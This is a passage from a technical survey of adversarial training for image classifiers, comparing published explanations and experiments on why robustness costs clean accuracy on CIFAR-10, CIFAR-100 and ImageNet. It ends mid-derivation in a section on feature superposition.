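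A second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues bears more directly on what adversarial training discards. For each picture, they chose a target class and ran PGD, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until a standard network assigned the picture to that class. They then labelled the altered picture with the target class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like ordinary pictures, all mislabelled. The target class was random in one version and always the next class in the list in the other, so that every dog was labelled "frog" in the second version.

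A new network with standard training on the random version labelled 63.3% of the original test pictures correctly, and one trained on the fixed version labelled 43.7% correctly. Guessing would give 10%. The 43.7% is more striking, because a network that learned from the visible content would call real dogs frogs and score close to zero. On Restricted ImageNet, the two figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% and 33.4% on CIFAR-10.

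Patterns small enough to fit within the attacker's budget therefore help to predict the correct class of new, unaltered photographs. Adversarial training penalises a network for relying on them, which is also why clean accuracy falls in the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. But the experiment does not measure how much clean accuracy a network loses by ignoring these patterns. If a picture's visible features already identify its class, ignoring the small patterns does not reduce clean accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial dataset on which standard training learns non-robust features, while adversarial training finds a classifier with perfect clean and adversarial accuracy.

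Some adversarial examples do not use such patterns. Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. When Crawford and colleagues built the two mislabelled datasets from such examples, networks trained on them scored 11.3% and 7.8% on the original test set, about as well as guessing. To estimate how common these examples are, Crawford and colleagues checked whether successful attacks on one standard network also changed the outputs of four others that differed only in their random starting weights. At a budget of 1/255, 64% of the successful attacks had little effect on the other networks, compared with 0.2% at 8/255.

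Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network so that small changes to its weights do not raise the loss much. Crawford and colleagues found that, without adversarial training, it removed many blind spots but left the features as fragile as before. The average ℓ∞ change needed to alter the features was 0.013 both with and without the method, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. Earlier work had found that it does not lower clean accuracy. These results fit the view that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by giving up features, not by closing blind spots. The support is weak, however, because sharpness-aware minimisation gives little protection, with an adversarial accuracy of only 7.5% at 3/255.

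### Networks too small for the task

An adversarially trained network has to learn a more complicated boundary. A straight line may separate two groups of points, but if each point becomes a box containing all permitted changes, the boundary may have to bend around the boxes. Mądry and colleagues tested whether this requires a larger network. Their smallest network for classifying handwritten digits had two convolutional layers, of two and four filters, and a hidden layer of 64 units. They then doubled its size several times. The smallest network classified digits accurately after standard training, but after adversarial training at a budget of 0.3, it gave the same answer for every picture. Only larger versions learned to classify attacked digits.

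Madry and colleagues compared an ordinary residual network with one ten times as wide on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 92.7% to 79.4% in the narrower network, a loss of 13.3 points, but the wider one lost only 7.9 points. Larger networks also do better in more recent experiments. With ordinary adversarial training, Wang and colleagues measured 82.9% clean accuracy for ResNet-18 and 87.5% for the much larger WideResNet-28-10. The larger network's adversarial accuracy under AutoAttack was also about four points higher.

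However, a network can lose accuracy even when it is large enough to fit its training set. The adversarially trained network of Yang and colleagues fitted nearly all its training pictures, even under attack, and made most of its errors on new ones. A larger network might do better on new pictures, since size also influences which of many possible solutions training finds. That explanation would differ from the one that fits the digit experiment, where the small network could not learn even its training pictures.

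### Margins wider than the budget requires

A picture's margin in a given direction is how far it can move that way before the network changes its label. To resist attacks of 8/255, a network needs a margin of only 8/255 in every direction. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*, found that adversarial training widens the margin more than necessary along certain adversarial directions, and they attribute the loss of clean accuracy to this. If the boundary near a picture of a cat moves out to 20/255, the extra 12/255 does not help against the attack, but the larger "cat" region may contain pictures of dogs.

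Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy, helper-based adversarial training, adds deliberately mislabelled examples to limit the margin. They report a notable gain in clean accuracy without a loss of robustness. Wang and colleagues collected less favourable figures for CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. They list 59.2% clean and 23.8% adversarial accuracy for this method, compared with 56.6% and 25.0% for a ResNet-18 they trained themselves with ordinary adversarial training. The comparison is rough because the figures for the helper-based method come from an earlier publication with its own training settings.

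If excess margin is a problem, training should treat the pictures closest to the boundary differently, but researchers have disagreed about how. Some methods give these pictures more weight in training, on the grounds that they determine where the boundary lies. Others give them less weight or a weaker perturbation.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the perturbation directly. Their baseline was a ResNet-18 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, except that pictures the network mislabelled were left unperturbed. They called a correctly labelled picture a boundary sample if an attack of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit, could make the network mislabel it. They then reduced the perturbations to either 0.8/255 or zero, first for one group and then for the other, comparing boundary samples with the remaining correctly labelled pictures. The group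 not being reduced kept its full-strength perturbations.

Weakening the perturbations on boundary samples hardly changed adversarial accuracy and, at a suitable strength, raised clean accuracy. Weakening them on the other pictures greatly reduced adversarial accuracy. Wang and colleagues present these results only as curves, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with that of other changes. They conclude that fully perturbed boundary samples teach the network nothing that carries over to new pictures and only make the boundary more complicated. They describe the deeper cause as a misalignment between changes in the picture and changes in the network's internal representation. The experiment supports the practical conclusion but does not test the deeper cause, because it changes the perturbations and not the representation.

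An earlier experiment with weaker perturbations had a different outcome. *PUMA* (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a million generated pictures, with smaller perturbation budgets for individual pictures. The model gained clean accuracy but lost adversarial accuracy, which the paper attributes to the training attack being weaker overall. This is compatible with the result of Wang and colleagues, who weakened the attack only for pictures within 0.8/255 of the boundary. When they weakened it for the rest, clean accuracy also rose and adversarial accuracy fell.

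Wang and colleagues turned their finding into a training method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT). It perturbs boundary samples by at most 0.8/255 and also adds a penalty. For each picture, the computer makes two ordinary variants a and b, for instance by cropping and mirroring, and attacks both to obtain a′ and b′. The penalty is small when

f(λa′ + (1 − λ)b′) ≈ λf(a) + (1 − λ)f(b)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. A blend of the two attacked pictures should therefore produce the same blend of the predictions for the unattacked ones. The aim is for predictions to change gradually as the picture changes.

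The table compares RAAT with ordinary adversarial training at 8/255. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by adversarial accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small images in 200 classes.

| Pictures and network | Ordinary adversarial training | RAAT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.69% / 47.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% / 50.96% | 87.54% / 51.76% |
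| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 58.53% / 25.65% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95% / 27.27% | 59.89% / 27.81% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32% / 17.07% | 46.77% / 17.88% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 47.79% / 20.00% | 49.32% / 21.30% |

RAAT raises adversarial accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 points over ordinary adversarial training in every row, while clean accuracy rises by up to two points or stays about the same. But the gains in clean accuracy are small compared with the loss from adversarial training. A ResNet-18 with standard training reaches about 94% on CIFAR-10, which is still more than ten points higher than with RAAT.

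It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the treatment of boundary samples. An earlier method, Cons-AT, penalises a network for giving different predictions on two attacked variants of the same picture. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached 83.42% clean accuracy and 47.72% adversarial accuracy. RAAT is only 0.27 and 0.22 points better, about as much as results vary between runs. However, Wang and colleagues found that each half of RAAT improved both accuracies when used alone. When they added RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger training procedure from 2023, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 82.09% to 82.76% and adversarial accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%.

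### Pictures that networks find hard

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures by difficulty, measured by how often networks mislabelled them during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest from training raised an adversarially trained network's adversarial accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered its clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the 10,000 easiest left clean accuracy almost unchanged and lowered adversarial accuracy to 49.7%.

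They also trained networks on each set of 10,000 pictures alone. With standard training, the hard pictures were nearly as useful as the easy ones, giving 77.6% clean accuracy compared with 78.5%. With adversarial training, the easy pictures gave 61.6% clean and 39.6% adversarial accuracy, while the hard ones gave only 19.9% and 8.7%. Hard pictures evidently contain patterns that help a standard network but that an adversarially trained one can barely use. This fits the second experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, but here the training pictures were unaltered photographs with their original labels.

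Lee and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can fit hard pictures only by memorising them. Networks trained on all the pictures labelled up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest ones correctly under attack, while networks trained without those 5,000 got none of them right. The complete failure of the second group is less surprising because Lee and colleagues chose those pictures for being hard to label.

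The two 2026 studies seem to conflict on clean accuracy. Removing hard pictures lowered it, whereas weakening the perturbations on boundary samples raised it. The reason may be that a picture with a weaker perturbation stays in the training set with its label, so the network can still learn from its content. The pictures also differ, because the network labels boundary samples correctly at that point in training, while the hardest pictures are those that networks keep getting wrong. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, such misclassified pictures already entered training without a perturbation.

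### Colour detectors and object detectors

Adversarial training also changes what the individual units of a network respond to. In *Concept-Monitor*, Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) trained two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, one with standard training and one adversarially at 8/255, with otherwise identical settings. The standard network had 94.29% clean accuracy, while the adversarially trained network had 83.42% clean accuracy and 50.00% adversarial accuracy under PGD.

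Khan and colleagues then used an automatic tool to name the concept that each neuron in the second-to-last layer detects. The tool shows the network a large set of varied pictures and records which ones activate a neuron. A separate model, trained on pictures and text, scores how well each picture matches words such as "red", "striped" or "car". The tool then assigns the neuron the word whose scores best match its activations. They counted a neuron as interpretable if the match exceeded a threshold.

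The adversarially trained network had 30 interpretable neurons for colours, compared with 2 in the standard network, but it had fewer for objects, scenes and parts of objects. The standard network had 15 neurons that detected dogs, 11 for cars and 10 for cats, while the adversarially trained one had 1 for dogs, 3 for cars and 3 for cats. The two networks were more alike early in training and diverged after the fifth pass through the training set.

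Khan and colleagues suggest that neurons that detect objects often depend on fine patterns that small perturbations disturb, while colours survive them, and that losing higher-level concepts may be a significant cause of the lower clean accuracy. This is plausible, but the evidence is only a correlation. Adversarial training changed both the neurons and the accuracy, and Khan and colleagues did not change the neurons alone to see whether accuracy changed too. The causation could also run the other way, because a network that often confuses dogs with cats is unlikely to have many neurons that detect only dogs. One could check this by stopping standard training when clean accuracy reaches 83% and counting the neurons that detect objects.

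The finding is also limited to one type of network, one layer and one dataset. Khan and colleagues report the same pattern in several trained models, so it is probably not an accident of a single run. However, the counts depend on the naming tool and its threshold. A neuron that responds to a robust combination of shapes with no simple name would not count as interpretable.

Khan and colleagues also tested a training penalty that encourages neurons to cover a wider range of concepts. On photographs of places, it raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 47.5% to 48.3% but made little difference to the larger ResNet-50. These networks had standard training only, and the experiment did not measure adversarial accuracy.

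### Which explanations can be true together

Several of these causes can operate at once. A network that has to ignore fragile patterns must use more complicated ones, which take more capacity and data to learn. Needlessly wide margins can reduce accuracy further in a network of any size. The explanations predict different results from further changes to training.

If photographs resembled the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, nothing could replace the discarded features, and some loss of clean accuracy would remain at a fixed perturbation budget however large the network and the training set. If limited capacity is the main cause, the loss should shrink towards zero as networks grow. It shrank from 13.3 to 7.9 points in the comparison by Mądry and colleagues, but two network sizes are too few to tell where the decline would stop. Non-robust features might also come from interference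 between features inside the network. If so, reducing the overlap between features could make the network more robust without losing useful information.

If clean accuracy falls because of excess margin, better training can raise it without lowering adversarial accuracy. If it falls because training discards features that have no robust substitute, raising either accuracy should lower the other. The results for the boundary samples fit the first explanation, and those for the remaining pictures fit the second. This suggests that some of the perturbations in ordinary adversarial training are useless, but that avoiding them recovers only a small part of the lost clean accuracy.

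The predictions for concepts depend on why the object detectors disappear. If adversarial training loses them needlessly, a penalty that preserves them should raise clean accuracy without reducing adversarial accuracy. If adversarial training drops them because an attacker can manipulate them, the same penalty should raise clean accuracy but reduce adversarial accuracy. If their disappearance only results from poorer classification, preserving them may change neither accuracy.

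## The loss of clean accuracy in published robust models, and what has reduced it

Ordinary adversarial training lowers a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than ten points. The best published models lose much less. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust models with AutoAttack, lists each model's clean and adversarial accuracy but not the accuracy of a comparable standard network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added this comparison for 186 adversarially trained models.

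### The gap across 186 models

Bunzel's measure is a simple difference:

gap = clean accuracy of the robust model − accuracy of a standard reference model

A robust model with 87% clean accuracy has a gap of −8 points if the reference accuracy is 95%. The gap depends heavily on the reference, so Bunzel used several. One is the best standard model on Papers with Code, a site that collects published benchmark results. Another is a standard network with the same architecture as the robust model, or a similar one if nobody had published a figure for that architecture. The gaps in the table are averages, in percentage points.

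| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean adversarial accuracy | Gap to best standard model | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap to same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) |
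| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 models) |

The gap to the best standard model overstates how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, because the best standard models often have better architectures and were trained on far more images. Bunzel also computed the gaps without models that Papers with Code marks as using additional data, but the best ImageNet accuracy stays at 91.0%, which Bunzel attributes to CoCa, a model pretrained on billions of other images. The comparison by architecture is more informative, and it still shows a loss on every track, with the largest on CIFAR-100.

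The most robust models do better than the average:

| Track | Ten most robust models: mean clean accuracy | Ten most robust models: gap to best standard model | Most robust model: clean / adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.65% | −5.85 | 93.6% / 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 93.80% | −5.70 | 95.51% / 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 74.87% | −21.21 | 75.13% / 44.78% |
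| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 77.94% | −13.06 | 78.80% / 62.12% |

On all four tracks, the ten most robust models have higher clean accuracy than the average, by six points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget. Some differences between published models must therefore improve both accuracies, because if the models differed only in how much clean accuracy they had given up for adversarial accuracy, the most robust ones would have the lowest clean accuracy. The four record models all use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies the features of an already trained robust network. The newest model in Bunzel's data is also from 2024, so later models may have surpassed their clean and adversarial accuracies.

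Bunzel counts two cases in which a robust model beats its matched reference, by 0.40 points on the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 track and by 0.39 on ImageNet. These are the largest margins on their tracks. The MeanSparse model also beats its reference on the ℓ2 track, by 0.17 points. Neither ℓ2 margin means much, because a small network, WideResNet-28-10, reaches 96.0% with standard training, which is more than either robust model achieves. Bunzel also found no published standard accuracy for the MeanSparse model's architecture, WideResNet-70-16, and used the 95.34% of the smaller WideResNet-40-8 instead. The ImageNet reference has the same architecture as the robust model, but it may be easy to beat, because Bunzel took many ImageNet references from networks trained with an older recipe even where an improved one was available.

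Such substitutions affect 94 of the 184 models for which Bunzel found a match, all of them on the CIFAR tracks. The references come from published tables and model collections, where training recipes vary, and the CIFAR lists on Papers with Code have only 20 to 22 entries. Some figure captions in *VanillaBench* also contradict its tables. One gives the ImageNet reference as 93.58%, although the best standard accuracy in the tables is 91.0%. The averages are reliable enough to show that a loss of several points is normal, but differences of less than a point mean little.

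### Why a leaderboard cannot show the cause

Comparing robust models with standard models of the same architecture removes one difference between them, but they still differ in training images, training time and many settings. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, although Bunzel writes that it does. About a quarter of the models on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track used additional data, and many of the leading models without it used synthetic images. The standard WideResNets from 2016 used neither. If extra images help standard networks too, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by more than the table shows.

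Researchers also choose which models to publish. The leaderboard ranks models by adversarial accuracy, so a team that has trained ten versions has a reason to submit the most robust one, even if another has much better clean accuracy. Such choices also affect the yearly averages. The mean clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models was 84.56% in 2020, 93.16% in 2023 and 91.42% in 2024. The decline in 2024 probably happened because different kinds of models entered the list, as it is very unlikely that adversarial training had become worse.

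Finding out what improved the best models requires experiments that change one factor and hold the rest fixed. Several of the teams that set the records published such experiments.

### More pictures without more labels

Schmidt and colleagues proved for artificial data that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) showed that, for the same kind of data, the additional examples need no labels. A classifier trained on a few labelled examples can label the rest, and although some of its labels are wrong, the errors largely average out. The total number of examples needed is within a constant factor of the number needed with true labels.

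Carmon and colleagues then tried this on photographs. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled part of a collection of 80 million small pictures, so they trained a network to find more pictures in the collection that resembled the ten classes. They took the 50,000 best matches per class, leaving out any that were close to a test picture. They then applied robust self-training, which Raghunathan and colleagues later analysed, to these 500,000 pictures and the original 50,000, with TRADES as the adversarial training step.

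The result was 89.7% clean and 62.5% adversarial accuracy, up from 84.9% and 55.4% for the earlier TRADES network. AutoAttack did not exist yet, so the adversarial figures come from the strongest of several PGD-type attacks. They would probably be somewhat lower under AutoAttack.

The same paper contains one of the few fair comparisons of standard and adversarial training with the same extra pictures. Standard training on the 550,000 pictures gave 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% adversarial accuracy. Adversarial training on the same pictures lowered clean accuracy by 6.7 points. The extra pictures raised the standard network's accuracy by only 0.4 points, far less than they helped the robust one. This supports Raghunathan and colleagues' prediction that the loss shrinks as the training set grows.

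The extra images in SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, have true labels, so Carmon and colleagues could check how much it matters when those labels are missing. They used an attack budget of 4/255.

| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| 73,000 labelled and 531,000 unlabelled | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| 604,000 labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

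Nearly all the benefit came from the pictures themselves, plausibly because the TRADES robustness term does not use the correct label. Returns diminish, since on CIFAR-10 the first 100,000 unlabelled pictures gave about half the improvement that all 500,000 did. The pictures also have to be reasonably relevant, although robustness still improved noticeably when half of them were random.

### Generated pictures

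Many tasks have no large collection of similar photographs. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) looked for ways to improve adversarial accuracy using only the original CIFAR-10 training set. They started with a network that had 57.14% adversarial accuracy.

One obstacle was robust overfitting, in which adversarial accuracy on test pictures rises and then falls during adversarial training, while on training pictures it keeps rising. Researchers usually avoid this by stopping training early, but Rebuffi and colleagues combined two techniques instead. CutMix replaces part of a training picture with part of another, which prevents the late decline. Weight averaging uses a running average of the network's weights over training, and it works best when the averaged networks are about equally good. Earlier studies had found CutMix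 and similar methods useless for adversarial training, but CutMix combined with weight averaging raised adversarial accuracy to 60.07%.

Pictures from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, helped more, raising adversarial accuracy to 63.58% without CutMix and 64.20% with it. The generator was trained only on the 50,000 original training pictures. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the benefit to diversity, because a generator can produce pictures that resemble unseen ones, while a picture made by CutMix stays close to the training pictures it came from. Clean accuracy also rose, from 85.3% for the network they started from to 88.5% for the final one.

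*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept almost the same procedure but used a newer generator. Its largest network reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10. The previous best result with generated pictures was 88.74% and 66.11%, using the same architecture and twice as many of those pictures.

Their experiments on a smaller network, WideResNet-28-10, show the effect of the number of pictures. The amount of training was the same in every row, because generated pictures replaced repeated originals. The figures are the best values reached during training.

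| Generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55% | 54.37% |
| 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% |
| 500,000 | 90.76% | 62.76% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% |

With the same network and number of training steps, adding the first million generated images raised clean accuracy by 6.6 points and adversarial accuracy by nine. This is strong evidence that a shortage of training images causes part of the loss of clean accuracy. The generated images also ended robust overfitting. Without them, adversarial accuracy had dropped to 45.29% by the end of training.

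The next 49 million pictures added very little, partly because a run of this length uses only about 15 million of the 50 million generated pictures. Wang, Pang and colleagues also suspect that the network was too small to make use of the extra pictures. With 20 million generated pictures, lengthening training from 400 to 2,400 passes raised clean accuracy from 91.3% to 92.6% and adversarial accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%. Without generated pictures, going from 400 to 800 passes lowered both.

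The quality of the generated pictures also matters. It is usually measured by the FID score, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when they are more alike. A million pictures with a very poor FID of 35.5 still gave better results than none, with 88.9% clean and 57.8% adversarial accuracy. With an FID of 1.8, these rose to 91.1% and 63.4%.

More data improved the trade-off but did not remove it. In Zhang and colleagues' original TRADES experiment, raising β from 2 to 5 increased adversarial accuracy by 2.4 points and reduced clean accuracy by 3.5 points. With a million generated images, Wang, Pang and colleagues gained 1.0 point of adversarial accuracy and lost 1.3 points of clean accuracy. The ratio of loss to gain is similar, although both accuracies are now much higher. Above β = 5, clean accuracy continued to fall and adversarial accuracy stopped rising.

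The method also improved both kinds of accuracy on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, the largest network reached 75.22% clean and 42.67% adversarial accuracy, compared with 63.56% and 34.64% for the previous best without external data. On Tiny-ImageNet, the gain depended heavily on the generator's training data. A network trained without generated pictures had 51.56% clean and 21.56% adversarial accuracy. Adding pictures from a generator trained only on Tiny-ImageNet raised these figures by about two points each, while using a generator trained on the full ImageNet raised them to 65.19% and 31.30%. Tiny-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the second generator had learned from many more photographs of the same classes, possibly including some test pictures.

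### Larger networks and a projected ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more computation could take this approach. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 pictures of varying quality, and fitted the formula

L = A / N^a + B / D^b + E

where L is the TRADES loss on test pictures, N the number of weights, D the number of training pictures, and E the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and training set. A, B, a and b are fitted constants. Poorer pictures increase B and E. Since the TRADES loss covers both clean and attacked pictures, the formula predicts a combination of the two accuracies.

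Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so there is a best way to divide a given amount of it between network size and pictures. With good generated pictures, the two should grow at about the same rate, so four times the computation should go into a network twice as large and twice as many pictures. By this standard, Wang, Pang and colleagues had used too large a network and trained it for too short a time. Bartoldson and colleagues spent the same computation on a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million and got 93.11% clean and 71.59% adversarial accuracy. Clean accuracy was almost the same as before, adversarial accuracy was 0.9 points higher, and the network takes less than a third of the computation to run.

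Their largest network reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% adversarial accuracy. Compared with the 2023 record, clean accuracy rose by 0.4 points and adversarial accuracy by three, so at this level more computation mostly improves robustness. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, which by their formula is at least about five times as many as the 2023 record needed. They estimate that Llama-7B, a language model from 2023, took only about 40 times as many, even though the classifier just sorts tiny images into ten classes.

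The fitted formula predicts that adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. The exact figures are very uncertain because they extrapolate about nine orders of magnitude beyond the experiments and assume that architectures and training methods stay the same. It is safer to conclude that scale alone will not improve adversarial accuracy much further.

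A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked pictures no longer show what their label says. To test this, three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, labelled the 2,629 attacked test pictures that the best network got wrong. Assuming people label all the other attacked pictures correctly, the average person would score 90.46%. The team classed 727 of the 2,629 pictures as invalid because too few of the four raters recognised the labelled object. In 39% of these invalid pictures, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network. One was a picture of a horse that no longer looked like a horse to them.

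This qualifies the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what a photograph shows. The assumption nearly always holds for attacks on a standard network, because the changes look like noise. An attack on a very robust network has to change visible shapes, and 8/255 is sometimes enough to do this in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. Clean and adversarial accuracy can conflict on these pictures, as in Zhang and colleagues' stripes example, but they make up at most about 7% of the test set.

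The study was small, and the raters were not independent. People also misread some of the unaltered versions of these pictures, which are harder than average. The match between the human score of 90.46% and the predicted ceiling of about 90% could be a coincidence. Without the invalid pictures, the best network's adversarial accuracy would be 79.5% and the average person's 96.5%, so most of the gap remains.

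### Changing only a few weights

Generated data and larger networks make training require more computation. Another approach is to start with an accurate standard network and change as little of it as possible, to try to preserve its clean accuracy. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) tested a version of this in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*. They ran one pass of adversarial training, recorded the size of the loss gradient for each weight, and selected the 5% of weights with the largest gradients in the network's main layers. They then adversarially trained only those weights.

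The selected weights are important for robustness. When Wang, Ding and Wang set the top 5% to zero in a fully trained robust network, adversarial accuracy under PGD fell from 43.6% to 3.7%. Setting a random 5% to zero lowered it only to 39.5%. Removing the top 5% also reduced clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%, so the network needs these weights for clean images too.

The table compares sparse training with adversarial training of all weights on CIFAR-10, without generated images. ViT-B, ViT-S and Swin-B are transformers pretrained on ImageNet with standard training.

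| Network | Standard training: clean | All weights: clean / AutoAttack | Sparse: clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 96.26% | 85.04% / 41.16% | 82.55% / 41.61% |
| ViT-S | 94.49% | 83.09% / 40.53% | 78.13% / 38.47% |
| Swin-B | 87.26% | 72.00% / 35.92% | 67.37% / 33.20% |

Sparse training gave nearly the same adversarial accuracy as full training, but its clean accuracy was 2.5 to 5 points lower. On ViT-B, clean accuracy fell 13.7 points below the standard network's, although over 95% of the weights had not changed. This counts against the idea that adversarial training loses clean accuracy because it needlessly disturbs the whole network. In one case, with the TRADES loss on ViT-B, sparse training had slightly higher clean accuracy than full training (87.0% vs. 86.2%) and slightly lower adversarial accuracy under AutoAttack.

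The method's practical advantage is that it reduced peak memory use from 6.6 to 5.6 gigabytes, though training took as long as before. Wang, Ding and Wang describe their results as an improvement in the trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy, but they acknowledge as a limitation that clean accuracy is usually lower than with full training. Sparse training compared favourably with LoRA, another method that trains few weights, and had higher accuracy of both kinds on CIFAR-10 for all three networks.

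### Mixing a standard and a robust network

It is also possible to leave both kinds of network unchanged and combine their answers. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, calculate

p(x) = (1 − α) · p_std(x) + α · p_rob(x)

where p_std and p_rob are the class probabilities from a standard and a robust network, and α is at least one half. The method relies on a difference in confidence. Robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, and this holds even if the right answers are for attacked pictures and the wrong ones for unaltered pictures. The standard network can therefore decide when the robust one is unsure. Under attack the standard network is almost always wrong, but a confident robust network outvotes it.

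Bai and colleagues strengthen this effect in two ways. They let the standard network put all its probability on one class, so that an attacker cannot make it more confident. They also pass the robust network's scores through a three-parameter function that makes confident predictions more confident and flattens unsure ones. For CIFAR-100, α is 0.986, so the standard network adds 0.014 to the probability of the class it predicts. This can change the robust network's prediction only if the robust network's adjusted probability for that class is within about 0.014 of its highest.

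| Dataset | Standard network: clean | Robust network: clean / adversarial | Mixture: clean / adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% | 75.22% / 42.67% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 86.18% | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

Mixing raised clean accuracy but lowered adversarial accuracy, whereas extra data raised both. The trade-off varied greatly between datasets. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 7.9 points and adversarial accuracy fell by 0.9, a far better trade-off than in any of the TRADES experiments. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 1.9 points and adversarial accuracy fell by 1.4, about the same trade-off that Wang, Pang and colleagues got by lowering β from 5 to 2.

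The loss of adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-100 is small because the robust network mislabels a quarter of the test pictures even without an attack. These pictures already count as failures under attack, so using the standard network's label for them loses nothing. Adversarial accuracy falls on pictures that the robust network labels correctly under attack but with little confidence, because the standard network's wrong output can now outweigh the robust network's correct one. The fragile patterns that adversarial training discards can therefore still be useful on pictures for which the robust features are not enough.

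Testing a mixture requires a carefully designed attack, because the standard network's all-or-nothing output has no useful gradient and could make the mixture look more robust than it is. Bai and colleagues gave AutoAttack the gradient of a smoother version of the mixture and let it largely bypass the function that adjusts the robust network's confidence. Without the bypass, the CIFAR-100 mixture would have scored 42.97% instead of 41.80%.

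Mixing requires almost no training. An attack on 1,000 pictures runs for one to three hours on a single graphics processor, and choosing the adjustable numbers then takes seconds on a laptop. But every picture has to pass through two networks, which increased computation per picture by 25% on CIFAR-10 and 39% on CIFAR-100, and doubled it on ImageNet. The standard networks had been pretrained on large outside datasets, so part of the gain in clean accuracy comes from data that the robust networks were not trained on.

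To compare mixing with TRADES, Bai and colleagues mixed two networks of the same architecture, one with standard training and one trained with TRADES at β = 6. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the mixture offered better combinations of the two accuracies than TRADES networks trained at intermediate values of β. A single TRADES network as large as the whole mixture did no better than the smaller one. However, they trained the larger network only on the original pictures and with the smaller network's settings, which they acknowledge were probably unsuitable. Bartoldson and colleagues found that larger networks need more pictures to benefit from their size, so this test does not rule out a single network matching the mixture.

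## Experiments on overlapping features inside networks

In the explanations so far, fragility comes from the data, the size of the training set or the training procedure. It may also come from how a network stores features. If the features interfere with each other, an attacker can exploit the interference. Keeping them apart, as some regularised concept structures are meant to do, might then protect the network.

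### Features that share dimensions

A layer with m units outputs m numbers for each picture, which can be treated as a point in m-dimensional space. Researchers often assume that a network represents a feature, such as fur or wheels, as a direction in this space, and that the point lies further in that direction when the feature is more strongly present. At most m directions can be at right angles to each other. In superposition, a network stores more than m features, so some of their directions overlap.

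If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the layer's output is h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. Reading feature j back from it gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

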